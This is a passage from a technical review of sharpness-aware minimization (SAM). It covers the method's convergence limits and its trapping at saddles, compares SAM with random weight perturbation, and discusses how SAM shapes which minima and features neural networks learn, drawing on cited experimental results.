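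In *An SDE for Modeling SAM*, Monzio Compagnoni, Biggio and colleagues (2023) prove a general version for quadratic losses in the limit of small learning rates. A saddle attracts SAM wherever ‖g0‖ is at most ρ times the strength of the weakest downward curvature. Every such saddle has this region around it at any radius ρ, and reducing ρ shrinks the region but doesn't remove it. A maximum can also attract SAM, as *Monge SAM* (2025) also finds for perturbations that are large relative to the local curvature.

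In an experiment with a linear autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce its input, Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues started SAM at various distances from a known saddle. SAM trained immediately when the starting scale was 0.005 or more. At 0.001 or less it did not move, while the other optimizers they tried escaped the saddle.

Those runs computed each gradient on the whole training set. With noisy gradients, the weights can escape. In simulations of a close relative of SAM on a quadratic saddle, all the runs eventually escaped, though much more slowly than ordinary training with noise would have.

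*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It measured curvature for rare classes in unbalanced data and found that SAM with a high ρ reached points with little downward curvature, close to true minima. Its theoretical argument is for a version of SAM that doesn't fix the perturbation's length, and Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues had already criticised an earlier argument of this kind for relying on results proved for ordinary training. But the measurements don't depend on the theoretical argument, and they make me doubt that saddles often trap SAM in ordinary training with small batches.

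SAM can also stop at a point that is not flat. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Can Hallucinate Minimizers*, Park, Jang and colleagues (2025) prove that for some radii there are points, which they call hallucinated minimizers, where g1 is zero but g0 is not. The relative gradient error at such a point is exactly 1, the level at which the inequality no longer guarantees progress.

*Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima* (Si and Yun, 2023) gives an example in which SAM stalls away from a minimum. The loss is a sine wave with valleys 1.2ρ apart. From a point 0.2ρ up the side of a valley, an uphill shift of ρ crosses the crest and lands at the bottom of the next valley. The slope there is zero, so SAM stays where it is, although the slope at the unperturbed weights w is about 0.17Cρ. Nearby points also move towards this one, and from a random start SAM ends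 up at such a point with probability 1. This happens only when the valleys are narrow compared with the radius ρ, so the danger comes from large radii. Experiments on networks have also recorded stalling at large radii.

### What a constant radius costs in general

Si and Yun studied SAM as people run it, with a constant radius and with the gradient divided by its length. Earlier convergence proofs had assumed a radius that shrinks during training, or had dropped the division. The table gives Si and Yun's upper bounds after T steps. "Strongly convex" means that the curvature is at least μ > 0 everywhere.

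| Loss | Gradients from the full training set | Gradients from small batches |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | Excess loss falls roughly as 1/T² | Excess loss of up to 2C²ρ²/μ can remain |
| Convex | Average squared gradient falls as 1/√T | Average squared gradient of up to 4C²ρ² can remain |
| Nonconvex | Average squared gradient of up to C²ρ² can remain | A gradient length of up to about 3.2Cρ can remain |

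The C²ρ² term for nonconvex losses is the square of the floor Cρ. The sine wave shows that a better proof could not remove a term of order ρ² for these losses.

SAM's convergence on strongly convex losses may seem to contradict the endless bouncing on ½w². But Si and Yun use a learning rate that becomes smaller as the planned number of steps grows, and the width of the bounce is roughly proportional to the learning rate. With a constant learning rate the bounce never dies out. Dai, Ahn and Sra (2023), in *The Crucial Role of Normalization in Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, show this in a bound on the excess loss that remains:

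ηC³ρ² / (2μ(2 − ηC))

For ½w² with η = 1 and ρ = 0.1, this gives 0.005, exactly the loss at ±0.1.

Small batches cause a more serious problem. The average loss may curve upwards everywhere while the loss on a single batch curves downwards, and SAM computes both of its gradients on the same batch. In one of Si and Yun's examples, two batches out of three have a hill centred 7ρ/6 from the true minimum. SAM moves towards the top of that hill from anywhere within ρ of it, just as it did near the saddle, and never reaches the minimum. Si and Yun also construct a convex loss on which SAM gets stuck at an arbitrarily high value, for any radius. These are worst cases built for a proof, so we can't infer from them how often real batches behave like this.

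Later work mostly relaxes the assumptions or changes the radius. Oikonomou and Loizou (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, prove similar results without assuming bounded gradient noise. They also show that the excess loss falls to zero as 1/t if the radius and learning rate both shrink over time and the squared gradient is at least proportional to the excess loss. For nonconvex losses, Khanh and colleagues also use shrinking radii to get exact convergence in *Fundamental Convergence Analysis of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2024). Some methods increase the radius instead. In *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026), it grows as the gradient shrinks.

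### Leaving out the division

SAM's floor comes from dividing by ‖g0‖, which keeps the perturbation at full length however small the gradient is. Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced unnormalized SAM, which drops the division and uses ε = ρg0. The perturbation then shrinks with the gradient, and r is at most Cρ everywhere. On ½w² with ρ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1, the weight goes from 2 to −0.2 to 0.02 and on toward zero. Saddles are also less of a problem, since Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues find that a saddle attracts unnormalized SAM only if ρ is greater than 1 divided by the strength of its weakest downward curvature.

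Unnormalized SAM can become unstable when gradients are large. Dai and colleagues show that on strongly convex losses, SAM with normalization stays bounded at any learning rate below 2/C, the same limit as for gradient descent, while unnormalized SAM can diverge above 2/(C + ρC²). With C = 10 and ρ = 0.1, removing normalization halves the limit from 0.2 to 0.1.

The problem gets worse if curvature grows with the gradient, as researchers have observed in neural networks. Oikonomou and Loizou (2026) ran unnormalized SAM on L(w) = ¼w⁴ from w = 4, with ρ = 1/8 and a learning rate of 1/32. After two updates, the weight's magnitude was about 10¹¹. Plain gradient descent would have moved the weight from 4 to 2 in its first step.

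They then prove what any rule must do to keep r bounded on all such losses, if it shifts the weights along the gradient by an amount that depends only on the gradient's length. The shift must shrink at least in proportion to the gradient when the gradient is short, and it must stay below a fixed limit when the gradient is long. SAM fails the first requirement and unnormalized SAM the second. Their own rule meets both:

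ε = ρg0 / (a + b‖g0‖)

where the curvature never exceeds a + b‖g0‖. It keeps r at or below e^ρ − 1, which is less than 1 for ρ below about 0.69.

### Is the floor worth removing?

Some researchers think SAM is useful partly because it doesn't converge exactly to a minimum. The minima of a large network usually form a connected set, and the curvature varies along it. An optimizer that keeps bouncing can drift along this set instead of stopping at the first minimum it reaches.

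The loss ½(w₁w₂)² shows the mechanism. It is zero everywhere on the line w₁ = 0, and the curvature across that line is w₂², so the minima get flatter as w₂ approaches zero. Suppose SAM is near (0, 2), with ρ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1. w₁ then alternates between about 0.025 and −0.025. The gradient for w₂ at a shifted point is w₂ times the square of the shifted w₁, which is positive on both sides of the line, so every step lowers w₂, by about 0.003 at first. After roughly 550 steps, w₂ is down to 1 and the curvature has dropped from 4 to 1. The swings in w₁ narrow as the curvature falls, so the ordinary loss is lower too. Gradient descent would have stopped close to (0, 2).

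Bartlett, Long and Bousquet described this bouncing and drifting in *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022). Dai and colleagues tested it on a real network by starting a ResNet-18 from a deliberately bad minimum, with 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and 48% on the test images. Test accuracy stayed at 48% with ordinary training but kept rising with SAM, while SAM's training accuracy remained at 100%. Unnormalized SAM got stuck when ρ was small and left the set of minima when ρ was larger. The starting point was artificial, but SAM also kept improving from a minimum that full-batch gradient descent had found.

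Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late In Training* that SAM's preference for flat minima appears in the last phase of training. A fixed radius also distorts the gradient most in that phase, so clipping might remove both the distortion and the benefit. Adly and Le say that their analysis doesn't settle whether clipped SAM generalizes as well as the original.

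If the drift matters, methods that converge exactly should have lower accuracy. The 2025 experiments by Oikonomou and Loizou fit this, though the differences are small. They trained a wide 28-layer network with four values of ρ, and unnormalized SAM was never the best version. On CIFAR-100 it reached 81.12% at its best ρ, compared with 81.70% for SAM and 79.79% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 it was only 0.15 points behind SAM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had also found similar accuracy for the two versions on CIFAR-10.

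The accuracy gains in their 2026 results can't be credited to keeping the relative gradient error small, although they seem to suggest that it helps. A variant of their new rule that scales the perturbation by the loss instead of the gradient beat the best tuned version of SAM or unnormalized SAM by 0.3 to 0.5 points in all four combinations of two small networks and two datasets. But tuning included values of ρ up to 3, far above the 0.69 that guarantees an error below 1. The runs also left out momentum and weight decay, which most training uses.

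## Do worst-case perturbations teach more than random noise?

When trained for the same number of epochs, models usually reach higher accuracy on clean test images with SAM's worst-case perturbations than with random noise. Much of SAM's advantage seems to come from finding the perturbation on the same small batch of examples that the model then learns from. But SAM computes an extra gradient at every step, while random noise adds almost no computation. When both methods get the same amount of computation, an improved form of random noise does about as well.

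### How the gradient weights errors

SAM's perturbation follows g0, and g0 gives more weight to examples that the model gets wrong. Logistic regression is the simplest case. The model computes a score z = w · x and turns it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) that the answer is yes. With the usual loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer), the gradient over n examples is

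g0 = (1/n) × the sum over examples of (p − y) x

where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each example counts in proportion to p − y, the model's error on it.

Suppose that there are three examples, A, B and C, and that the right answer is always yes. Each example has one nonzero input, equal to 1, with a weight of its own. The weights are (3, 1, −2), so the model is confidently right about A, fairly sure about B and wrong about C. The sizes of the errors are 0.047, 0.269 and 0.881, which gives

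g0 = −(0.016, 0.090, 0.294)

With ρ = 0.5, the perturbation is ε = −(0.026, 0.146, 0.478), so C's weight moves almost 19 times as far as A's. This raises the average loss from 0.830 to 0.988. Random shifts of the same length raise it by only about 0.005 on average, because nearly half of them lower it.

An ordinary gradient step uses the same error weights, so ordinary training targets errors too. SAM computes the gradient again after the perturbation has raised the errors to 0.049, 0.299 and 0.923 for A, B and C. B's error grew by the largest proportion, 11%, because C's was already close to its maximum of 1. So the perturbation concentrates on C, the worst example, but the update doesn't give C a larger share of the weight than before.

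In a neural network, an example's influence also depends on how strongly its score responds to the weights. The error is measured against the label, so if an example is mislabelled, a correct prediction can look like a serious mistake.

The gap between worst-case and random shifts widens as the number of weights grows, because a random direction among k weights typically has a cosine of about 1/√k with the gradient, or about 0.0003 for 10 million weights. In *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2024) found that random noise had to have a radius roughly 100 times larger than a worst-case perturbation to raise the training loss of a trained ResNet-18 by a similar amount.

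### Why the perturbation needs a small batch

When several examples share one perturbation, the examples with the largest errors account for most of its length. A's weight moved by only 0.026 above, although the radius was 0.5. The last column below instead gives each example its own perturbation of length 0.5.

| Example | Score | Error at w | Error after the shared perturbation | Error after its own perturbation |
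|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.047 | 0.049 | 0.076 |
| B | 1 | 0.269 | 0.299 | 0.378 |
| C | −2 | 0.881 | 0.923 | 0.924 |

Perturbing each example separately hardly changes anything for C, but it shows how fragile the model's right answers on A and B are. In a real network, the examples also share weights, so a shift that hurts one example can help another, and a shared perturbation has to trade off its effects across examples.

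Foret and colleagues split each batch into groups of m examples, computed a separate ε and g1 for each group, and averaged the resulting gradients. On a small network trained on CIFAR-10, smaller groups tended to give better test accuracy. They called the corresponding measure m-sharpness and found that it predicted the gap between training and test performance better when m was small. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same benefit from small groups on CIFAR-100 and in networks without batch normalization.

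In *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025) measured both the gain and the downside for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with a batch size of 128.

| Examples per perturbation | Test accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Whole training set | 78.15% | not given |
| 128 (standard SAM) | 78.90% | 13.6 |
| 64 | 79.35% | 26.4 |
| 32 | 80.02% | 49.9 |
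| 16 | 80.47% | 92.2 |
| 8 | 80.72% | 175.5 |

The small groups are slow because one processor has to work through them one at a time. When training already runs on several processors, each can perturb its own share of the batch without adding time.

Their explanation is easiest to follow for unnormalized SAM, where ε = ρg for a group with gradient g. The gradient at the shifted weights is then approximately g + ρHg, with H the group's Hessian, and this is the gradient of the group's loss plus ½ρ‖g‖². Averaging over random groups of m examples gives the quantity that training lowers:

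L + ½ρ‖G‖² + (ρ/2m) tr(V)

G is the gradient over the whole training set, and tr(V) is the average squared distance between a single example's gradient and G. The last term penalises differences between the examples' gradients. It is 16 times as strong at m = 8 as at m = 128, and it disappears if the perturbation uses the whole training set. Ordinary SAM has no exact formula like this, but Luo and colleagues show that it follows a similar pattern.

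At the end of training, tr(V) was about 572 with ordinary training and 198 with SAM, which fits the theory. Luo and colleagues also used the theory to design a faster method, which gives examples with long gradients more weight in a single shared perturbation. It reached 79.31%, about the same as groups of 64, and took 12% longer than standard SAM, compared with 95% longer for groups of 64.

*mSAM* (2023) proves that, for a given learning rate and batch size, SAM cannot stay at any minimum that is too sharp for ordinary training, and SAM with small groups cannot stay at any minimum that is too sharp for SAM. Training with smaller groups should therefore end in minima at least as flat as those reached with larger groups, but the proof does not show that these minima classify better.

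### The part of the perturbation that helps

A batch's gradient can be split into a component along the full training set's gradient and a remainder specific to the batch. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Friendly Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, trained image classifiers with the weight perturbation ε along each part alone. Perturbing along the full-set component gave lower accuracy than ordinary training on several datasets, while perturbing along the batch-specific remainder gave a somewhat larger gain over ordinary training than SAM did.

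They also computed ε on larger batches. These batches always contained the update batch and were up to ten times its size. Accuracy gradually fell as the perturbation batch grew. This supports the results on group size, because the batch-specific part shrinks in a larger batch.

Friendly SAM estimates the shared component with a running average of past gradients and subtracts it before scaling ε to length ρ. It raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from SAM's 80.88% to 81.29%, and a ResNet-50's on ImageNet from 77.14% to 77.35%. It was also less sensitive to the radius. At twice the best radius on CIFAR-100, SAM's accuracy fell to 78.83%, while Friendly SAM's fell only to 80.30%.

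Li, Zhou and colleagues suggest that a shift along the shared component raises the loss on all the data, while the next update corrects for this only on the current batch. This may explain the results, but so could the variance penalty that Luo and colleagues found.

Although researchers usually call the batch-specific part gradient noise, it isn't random for the batch it came from. Li, Tao and colleagues showed this by computing ε on one batch and the update gradient on another, so that the perturbation kept its length and general character but no longer targeted the examples being learned. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 80.48% to 78.30%, almost to the 78.10% of ordinary training. Friendly SAM also reports little benefit from mismatched batches.

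This is the clearest evidence that targeting matters. If any disturbance of the right size were enough, the mismatched perturbation should have kept more of the gain. It isn't quite equivalent to random noise, though, because a gradient from another batch still contains the shared component, which seems to do harm.

### How much SAM gained over ordinary training

SAM's early reputation came from comparisons with ordinary training, not with random noise. Foret and colleagues ran each CIFAR experiment five times and gave ordinary training up to twice as many epochs as SAM. With basic data augmentation (random flips and crops), SAM lowered the error of a WideResNet-28-10, a wide 28-layer network, from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100. For a network with several other defences against overfitting, SAM lowered CIFAR-100 error only from 10.6% to 10.3%.

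Those CIFAR runs used eight processors, each computing its own perturbation on an eighth of the batch, so they already had some of the benefit of small groups.

On ImageNet the published error rates allow a comparison at roughly equal computation, with 100 epochs of SAM against 200 of ordinary training.

| Network | Ordinary training, 200 epochs | SAM, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.3% | 22.5% |
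| ResNet-101 | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 20.3% | 19.2% |

SAM was no better for the smallest network and clearly better for the largest. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-100 in 2025, when they compared 200 epochs of SAM with 400 of ordinary training. The ResNet-18 reached 78.90% accuracy with SAM and 78.91% without it, while SAM improved the ResNet-50 by 0.8 points and the WideResNet by 1.7. Using an extra gradient for SAM thus seems to help more than using it to train longer, but only for larger networks.

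### SAM and random noise side by side

In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) compared SAM directly with random weight perturbation (RWP). They wanted networks that would work on analog chips, which save energy by storing weights as physical conductances but introduce random errors into those weights.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs with SAM or Gaussian noise at various strengths. They then added Gaussian noise to the trained weights and measured test accuracy. The noise level σ is relative to the largest weight in each filter, a group of weights that detects one pattern. Each accuracy under noise is an average over three trained models, with ten noise draws per model.

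| Training | No test noise | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.03 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 79.31% | 77.24% | 71.95% | 56.21% | 47.09% |
| RWP, best level for each column | 78.96% | 77.65% | 76.26% | 71.04% | 61.36% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.2 | 81.15% | 78.71% | 75.27% | 64.36% | 53.61% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.3 | 80.27% | 79.12% | 76.82% | 66.51% | 52.93% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 78.34% | 77.31% | 74.41% | 63.27% | 47.16% |
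| SAM, ρ = 0.8 | 72.34% | 71.04% | 66.98% | 50.85% | 19.02% |

Without test noise, SAM with a modest radius raised accuracy by almost two points, while training with random noise slightly lowered it at every noise level. SAM also did better with test noise of σ = 0.02. The two were close at 0.03, and random noise was clearly better at 0.05 and 0.07. Six other networks of different depths and widths showed the same reversal between 0.02 and 0.07.

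SAM probably wins at low noise because its clean accuracy is higher. At σ = 0.02, the SAM model trained with ρ = 0.3 lost 1.15 points relative to its clean accuracy, and the best RWP model lost 1.04. Jacobson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from plots of noisy against clean accuracy. At σ = 0.07, resistance to noise matters more than clean accuracy. The best RWP model lost about 16 points, and the best SAM model lost more than 27.

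Random noise worked best when the training noise was stronger than the test noise. For a test level of 0.07, training at 0.07 gave 59.39% and training at 0.08 gave 61.36%. A bound similar to the one behind SAM may explain this. If the loss curves upwards on average over all directions, stronger noise raises the average loss, so a bound on new-data loss under strong noise also holds under weaker noise. The bound's penalty term also shrinks as the noise level σ grows. The theorem assumes small noise levels and shows only that extra training noise can tighten the bound, so the measurements are stronger evidence than the theorem.

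Every method trained for 200 epochs, which favoured SAM by giving it about twice the computation of RWP. Jacobson and colleagues also kept the weights from whichever epoch scored best on the noisy test, which probably raises all the scores a little and helps methods that peak early. SAM's accuracy under noise peaked and then declined, whereas models trained with strong random noise kept improving until training converged.

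### Vanishing gradients and a growing radius

The best radius for SAM stayed between 0.2 and 0.3 at every level of test noise, although stronger noise should require a larger radius, just as it required a higher σ in RWP. Setting ρ = 0.8 ruined the network even without test noise. Jacobson and colleagues attribute these results to the training process. They found that g1 was much shorter in SAM runs than in RWP runs, especially in the early epochs, and that the weights moved a much smaller total distance.

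On the two-weight bowl, a larger radius made g1 longer, but in a deep network the weights can move to a region where gradients are generally short. Jacobson and colleagues argue that SAM's perturbation raises the loss much more steeply than even strong random noise does, so its updates quickly push the weights towards these flat regions. They say training then stalls before it finds a low loss, a problem they call the flatness-induced vanishing gradient.

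The measurements fit that account but don't prove it, since a saddle point can also keep SAM close to where it started.

If the early epochs are the problem, the perturbation should start small. Jacobson and colleagues therefore raised it from zero to a maximum during training. In their quadratic schedule for random noise, the variance at step t is

σ² = σ_max² × (min(t, T) / T)²

where T is the length of the ramp, so σ itself grows in a straight line and then stays constant. SAM did best when the ramp took about the first quarter of training, and random noise when it took a little over half. The table compares the best constant setting with the quadratic ramp.

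| Test noise | SAM, constant | SAM, ramped | RWP, constant | RWP, ramped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 79.12% | 79.49% | 77.65% | 78.26% |
| 0.03 | 76.82% | 77.13% | 76.26% | 77.00% |
| 0.05 | 66.51% | 68.11% | 71.04% | 72.43% |
| 0.07 | 53.61% | 60.24% | 61.36% | 65.27% |

Ramping the radius helped most at high noise but did not change which method performed best. Jacobson and colleagues report that it raised SAM's best radius for accuracy under weight noise from 0.3 to 1.0. Their search over ramped radii also used a test noise level of 0.07, where the best constant radius was 0.2, narrowly ahead of 0.3. Whether the comparison is with 0.2 or 0.3, ramping let training use a radius that would have been far too large from the start.

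The ramp also appears to have improved the training itself. On Tiny-ImageNet with ρ = 0.4, accuracy on the training images under noise of 0.05 rose from 13% to 52%. The ramp differs from convergence proofs in which the radius shrinks over time, but it is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that SAM's tendency to reach flat minima appears late in training.

Simulations of two real memory technologies gave the same ranking. On the more accurate one, where the ordinary network kept its full 79.31% accuracy, SAM reached 80.28% with a constant radius and 80.84% with a ramp, while RWP stayed below 79%. On the noisier one, with a constant radius, RWP reached 73.96% and SAM 68.42%. Ramping the radius did not always help. On the noisier technology, it raised RWP slightly, to 74.33%, but lowered SAM to 66.16%.

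### Improving random noise

Random noise looks better in the experiments by Li, Tao and colleagues. Their plain RWP raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 78.10% to 80.21% on clean CIFAR-100 images, where Jacobson and colleagues saw no gain. The two groups used different data augmentation, weight decay and noise scales, and Li, Tao and colleagues also increased the noise gradually during training. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

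They find that noise has to be large to smooth the loss noticeably, but that large noise keeps training from converging. In their bound for k weights with independent noise of variance σ², the average squared gradient can stay as high as 2C²σ²k however long training runs. This resembles SAM's floor, with the expected squared length of the noise, σ²k, in place of ρ². The required radius makes the trade-off severe, because a radius 100 times larger makes such a term 10,000 times larger.

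Their main remedy mixes the gradient under noise with an ordinary one:

w ← w − η [λ × (gradient at w + ε) + (1 − λ) × (gradient at w)]

With λ = ½, the remaining term in the bound falls to a quarter. The two gradients come from different batches and don't depend on each other, so two processors can compute them at the same time, unlike SAM's. A second change, adaptive noise, perturbs a filter less if its past gradients have been large. This puts some information about the loss back into the noise without computing another gradient.

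| Method | Gradients per step | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 78.10% | 82.51% | 76.62% |
| RWP | 1 | 80.21% | 83.67% | 76.77% |
| Adaptive RWP | 1 | 80.71% | 83.96% | 77.02% |
| SAM | 2 | 80.48% | 84.68% | 77.15% |
| Mixed RWP | 2 | 81.18% | 84.37% | 77.82% |
| Mixed adaptive RWP | 2 | 81.38% | 84.62% | 78.04% |

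SAM and the mixed methods each compute two gradients per step. They perform about equally well on the WideResNet, and the mixed methods do better in the other two columns. Mixed RWP also outperformed SAM on ImageNet with three other networks, by 0.4 to 0.8 points. Adaptive RWP came close to SAM on ImageNet with half the computation.

Some of the mixed methods' advantage may come from seeing two different batches per step. But when the mixed adaptive method used the same batch twice on CIFAR-100, it lost only 0.24 points and still beat SAM. More data per step could matter more on ImageNet, where models usually stop training before they have learned all they could, as Li, Tao and colleagues point out. In Foret and colleagues' ImageNet runs, doubling ordinary training from 100 to 200 epochs cut a ResNet-50's error by 0.6 points, about as much as mixed RWP's lead over SAM on the same kind of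 network.

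## How does it change which solutions training prefers?

Two training methods can reach the same training loss, and even similar test accuracy, with very different networks. SAM moves training towards minima with low curvature, but low curvature alone doesn't explain its accuracy gains, because some of the flattest possible networks fail on new data. What the network learns during training explains more of the gains, and also helps to explain why plain SAM works well on images but makes language models slightly worse.

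### Which kind of sharpness SAM reduces

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so a small shift raises the loss only through curvature. The eigenvalues of the Hessian H measure this curvature along perpendicular directions, and their sum is the trace, tr(H). Wen, Ma and Li (*How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, 2022) worked out which minima training would favour at a very small radius if it minimised each of three losses exactly.

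| Loss that training minimises | Extra loss at a minimum | Favours minima with a low |
|---|---|---|
| Worst loss within ρ | ½ρ² × largest eigenvalue | largest eigenvalue |
| Loss after SAM's single uphill step | ½ρ² × smallest nonzero eigenvalue | smallest nonzero eigenvalue |
| Average loss over random shifts of length ρ | ρ² tr(H) / 2k, for k weights | trace |

Suppose a connected set of minima includes points with eigenvalue pairs (7, 6), (10, 1) and (8, 2). Minimising the worst loss would favour (7, 6), minimising the loss after one uphill step would favour (10, 1), and minimising the average would favour (8, 2).

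Wen and colleagues prove that when SAM uses the whole training set at every step, it lowers the largest eigenvalue, as minimizing the worst loss would. It doesn't end up at (10, 1), although one might expect it to because its derivation replaces the worst loss with the loss after one uphill step. Near a minimum, the bouncing described earlier gradually lines up with the most curved direction, and SAM's drift then reduces the curvature in that direction. Each step moves the weights by about ½ηρ² times the gradient of the largest eigenvalue, so a noticeable change takes on the order of 1/(ηρ²) steps, or 4,000 steps for η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05.

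Which solutions SAM favours depends on the term it drops from its gradient. With the term restored, training would follow the true gradient of the loss after one uphill step and would favour solutions with a low smallest eigenvalue, which does little to limit the worst case. That may be why Foret and colleagues got worse results when they restored it, although they trained on small batches, which the proof doesn't cover.

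If each step uses a single example, SAM lowers the trace instead. Once a model with one output fits an example, the loss on that example curves only along the direction in which changing the weights changes the model's output for it. The gradient must lie along that direction, and the curvature there is the only nonzero eigenvalue, so it equals the trace. Suppose one example's loss has curvature 10 along w₁ and another's has curvature 6 along w₂. Their average has curvatures 5 and 3. Full-batch SAM lowers the 5, while single-example SAM lowers the average of 10 and 6, which is 8, the trace of the average loss.

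Random noise penalises the trace too, but at the same radius its penalty is k times weaker, where k is the number of weights. The trace is also closer to the average over random shifts that SAM's generalization bound starts from. This fits the finding that SAM does better when fewer examples share a perturbation. But the proofs assume a tiny radius and learning rate, and Wen and colleagues do not resolve what happens at intermediate batch sizes, which are the ones people use.

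### Flat networks that fail on new data

Flat minima don't always generalize well, so lower curvature alone doesn't explain SAM's success. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) gives a small counterexample. Each input has 30 values, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the first two. A network with one hidden layer trains on 100 of the roughly one billion possible inputs.

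A network can fit the data by giving each training example its own hidden unit, which switches on only for that example. It then outputs 0 for all other inputs and gets almost all of them wrong. Another network computes the product with four hidden units and is always right. If the hidden units have a bias (an adjustable constant in their input), the two networks are equally sharp, and no network that fits the data is flatter.

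The proof uses the fact that, with squared error and a perfect fit, the trace equals 2/n times the sum, over the n examples, of the squared length of the output's gradient. On this task each squared length is at least 2√31, and both networks reach that minimum on every example.

Small changes to the network alter the result. The SAM runs below used one example at a time.

| Hidden layer | Do all the flattest networks generalize? | Did SAM's network generalize? |
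|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

In the network with a bias, SAM reached a much flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay but did much worse on new data, where its performance started to decline after 4,000 epochs. The network in the last row uses layer normalization, which rescales each example's activations to a standard length. Memorising networks are again among the flattest, but SAM found an equally flat network that generalizes almost perfectly, so something besides flatness must have determined which one it reached.

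Sharp networks can generalize well too, partly because rescaling the weights can change the sharpness without changing any output. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) compared test error with a sharpness measure that corrects for this rescaling, across several collections of models.

- Among 56 vision transformers for ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was close to zero or negative, so flatter models were no better and sometimes worse.
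- Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model that links images to text, flatter ones did consistently worse on sketches and other unusual images. High learning rates during fine-tuning had made them flatter but had probably also damaged features from the original training.
- Among 50 fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

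They also trained 200 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 under controlled conditions. Among networks trained with the same data augmentation, flatter ones had lower test error. But across all the networks, the rank correlation was 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another.

These comparisons show that a model's sharpness isn't enough to predict how well it generalizes. They don't test what happens when SAM flattens a particular model, since the models differ in many other ways. Which measure of sharpness is more useful also depends on the data. In a simplified linear model, Andriushchenko and colleagues show that a suitably scaled average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' sizes, while the worst-case version equals the largest size. The coefficients (2, 0, 0) are therefore flatter than (1, 1, 1) on average but sharper in the worst case. Average-case sharpness is the better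 guide when only a few inputs matter, and worst-case sharpness is better when many matter about equally.

### Fewer active features

SAM also changes a network's activations. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues, 2023) measures a layer's feature rank, the number of independent directions that account for 99% of the variation in its activations. In five public ImageNet models, SAM lowered the rank by 7% to 35% halfway through the network and by 3% to 11% at the last layer. In one model, SAM raised the rank from 301 to 477 three quarters of the way through.

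They explain the mechanism for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. To first order, SAM adds ρ‖g0‖ to the loss. For a single example, the length of g0 is proportional to the error times the length of the output's gradient. That gradient includes the hidden activations, so smaller activations mean a smaller penalty. Each SAM update includes a component that lowers the input to every active unit. If a unit isn't needed to fit the data, its input can fall below zero for every example.

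In one test, a network with 100 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. SAM reduced the feature rank from 19 to 4, and at ρ = 0.6 only 10 units responded to at least one training example. The weights also grew larger, so SAM wasn't simply acting as weight decay. In a ResNet-18, also at ρ = 0.6, 77% of the units in the last block were active, compared with 100% after ordinary training. Rank fell similarly in transformers, but mainly because of their attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input.

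If lower rank caused the better accuracy, forcing a network to have lower rank should improve accuracy. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this by narrowing the last layer of a network trained to match photographs with captions.

| Change from ordinary training | Error for images | Error for text |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow last layer | −0.6 points | +0.7 points |
| SAM | −4.7 points | −3.0 points |

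They conclude that low rank is a useful side effect, for example for faster image search, but not the reason for better generalization. The effect of the radius ρ supports this, since rank kept falling as they raised ρ, while test error fell and then rose again.

### Easy and hard features

In many datasets, more than one feature predicts the right answer. In the Waterbirds images, water birds usually appear over water and land birds over land, so a network can do well by relying mostly on either the bird or the background. Ordinary training tends to learn the easier feature well and the harder one poorly. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) tested whether SAM reduces this tendency in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*.

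They froze each trained network and fitted a linear classifier, or probe, to its last-layer representations. The probe's data lacked the usual link between the two features, so the probe could do well only if the network had represented the feature being tested. The table shows the probes' error rates, averaged over four training runs.

| Dataset | Easy feature, ordinary training | Easy feature, SAM | Hard feature, ordinary training | Hard feature, SAM |
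|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 10.9% | 8.7% | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | 11.7% | 7.8% | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR with MNIST digits | 0.1% | 0.1% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST with MNIST digits | 5.8% | 0.3% | 11.6% | 10.5% |

SAM improved the hard feature every time, but on Waterbirds and Fashion-MNIST it improved the easy feature more. The probes therefore show better features, but not always a better balance between them.

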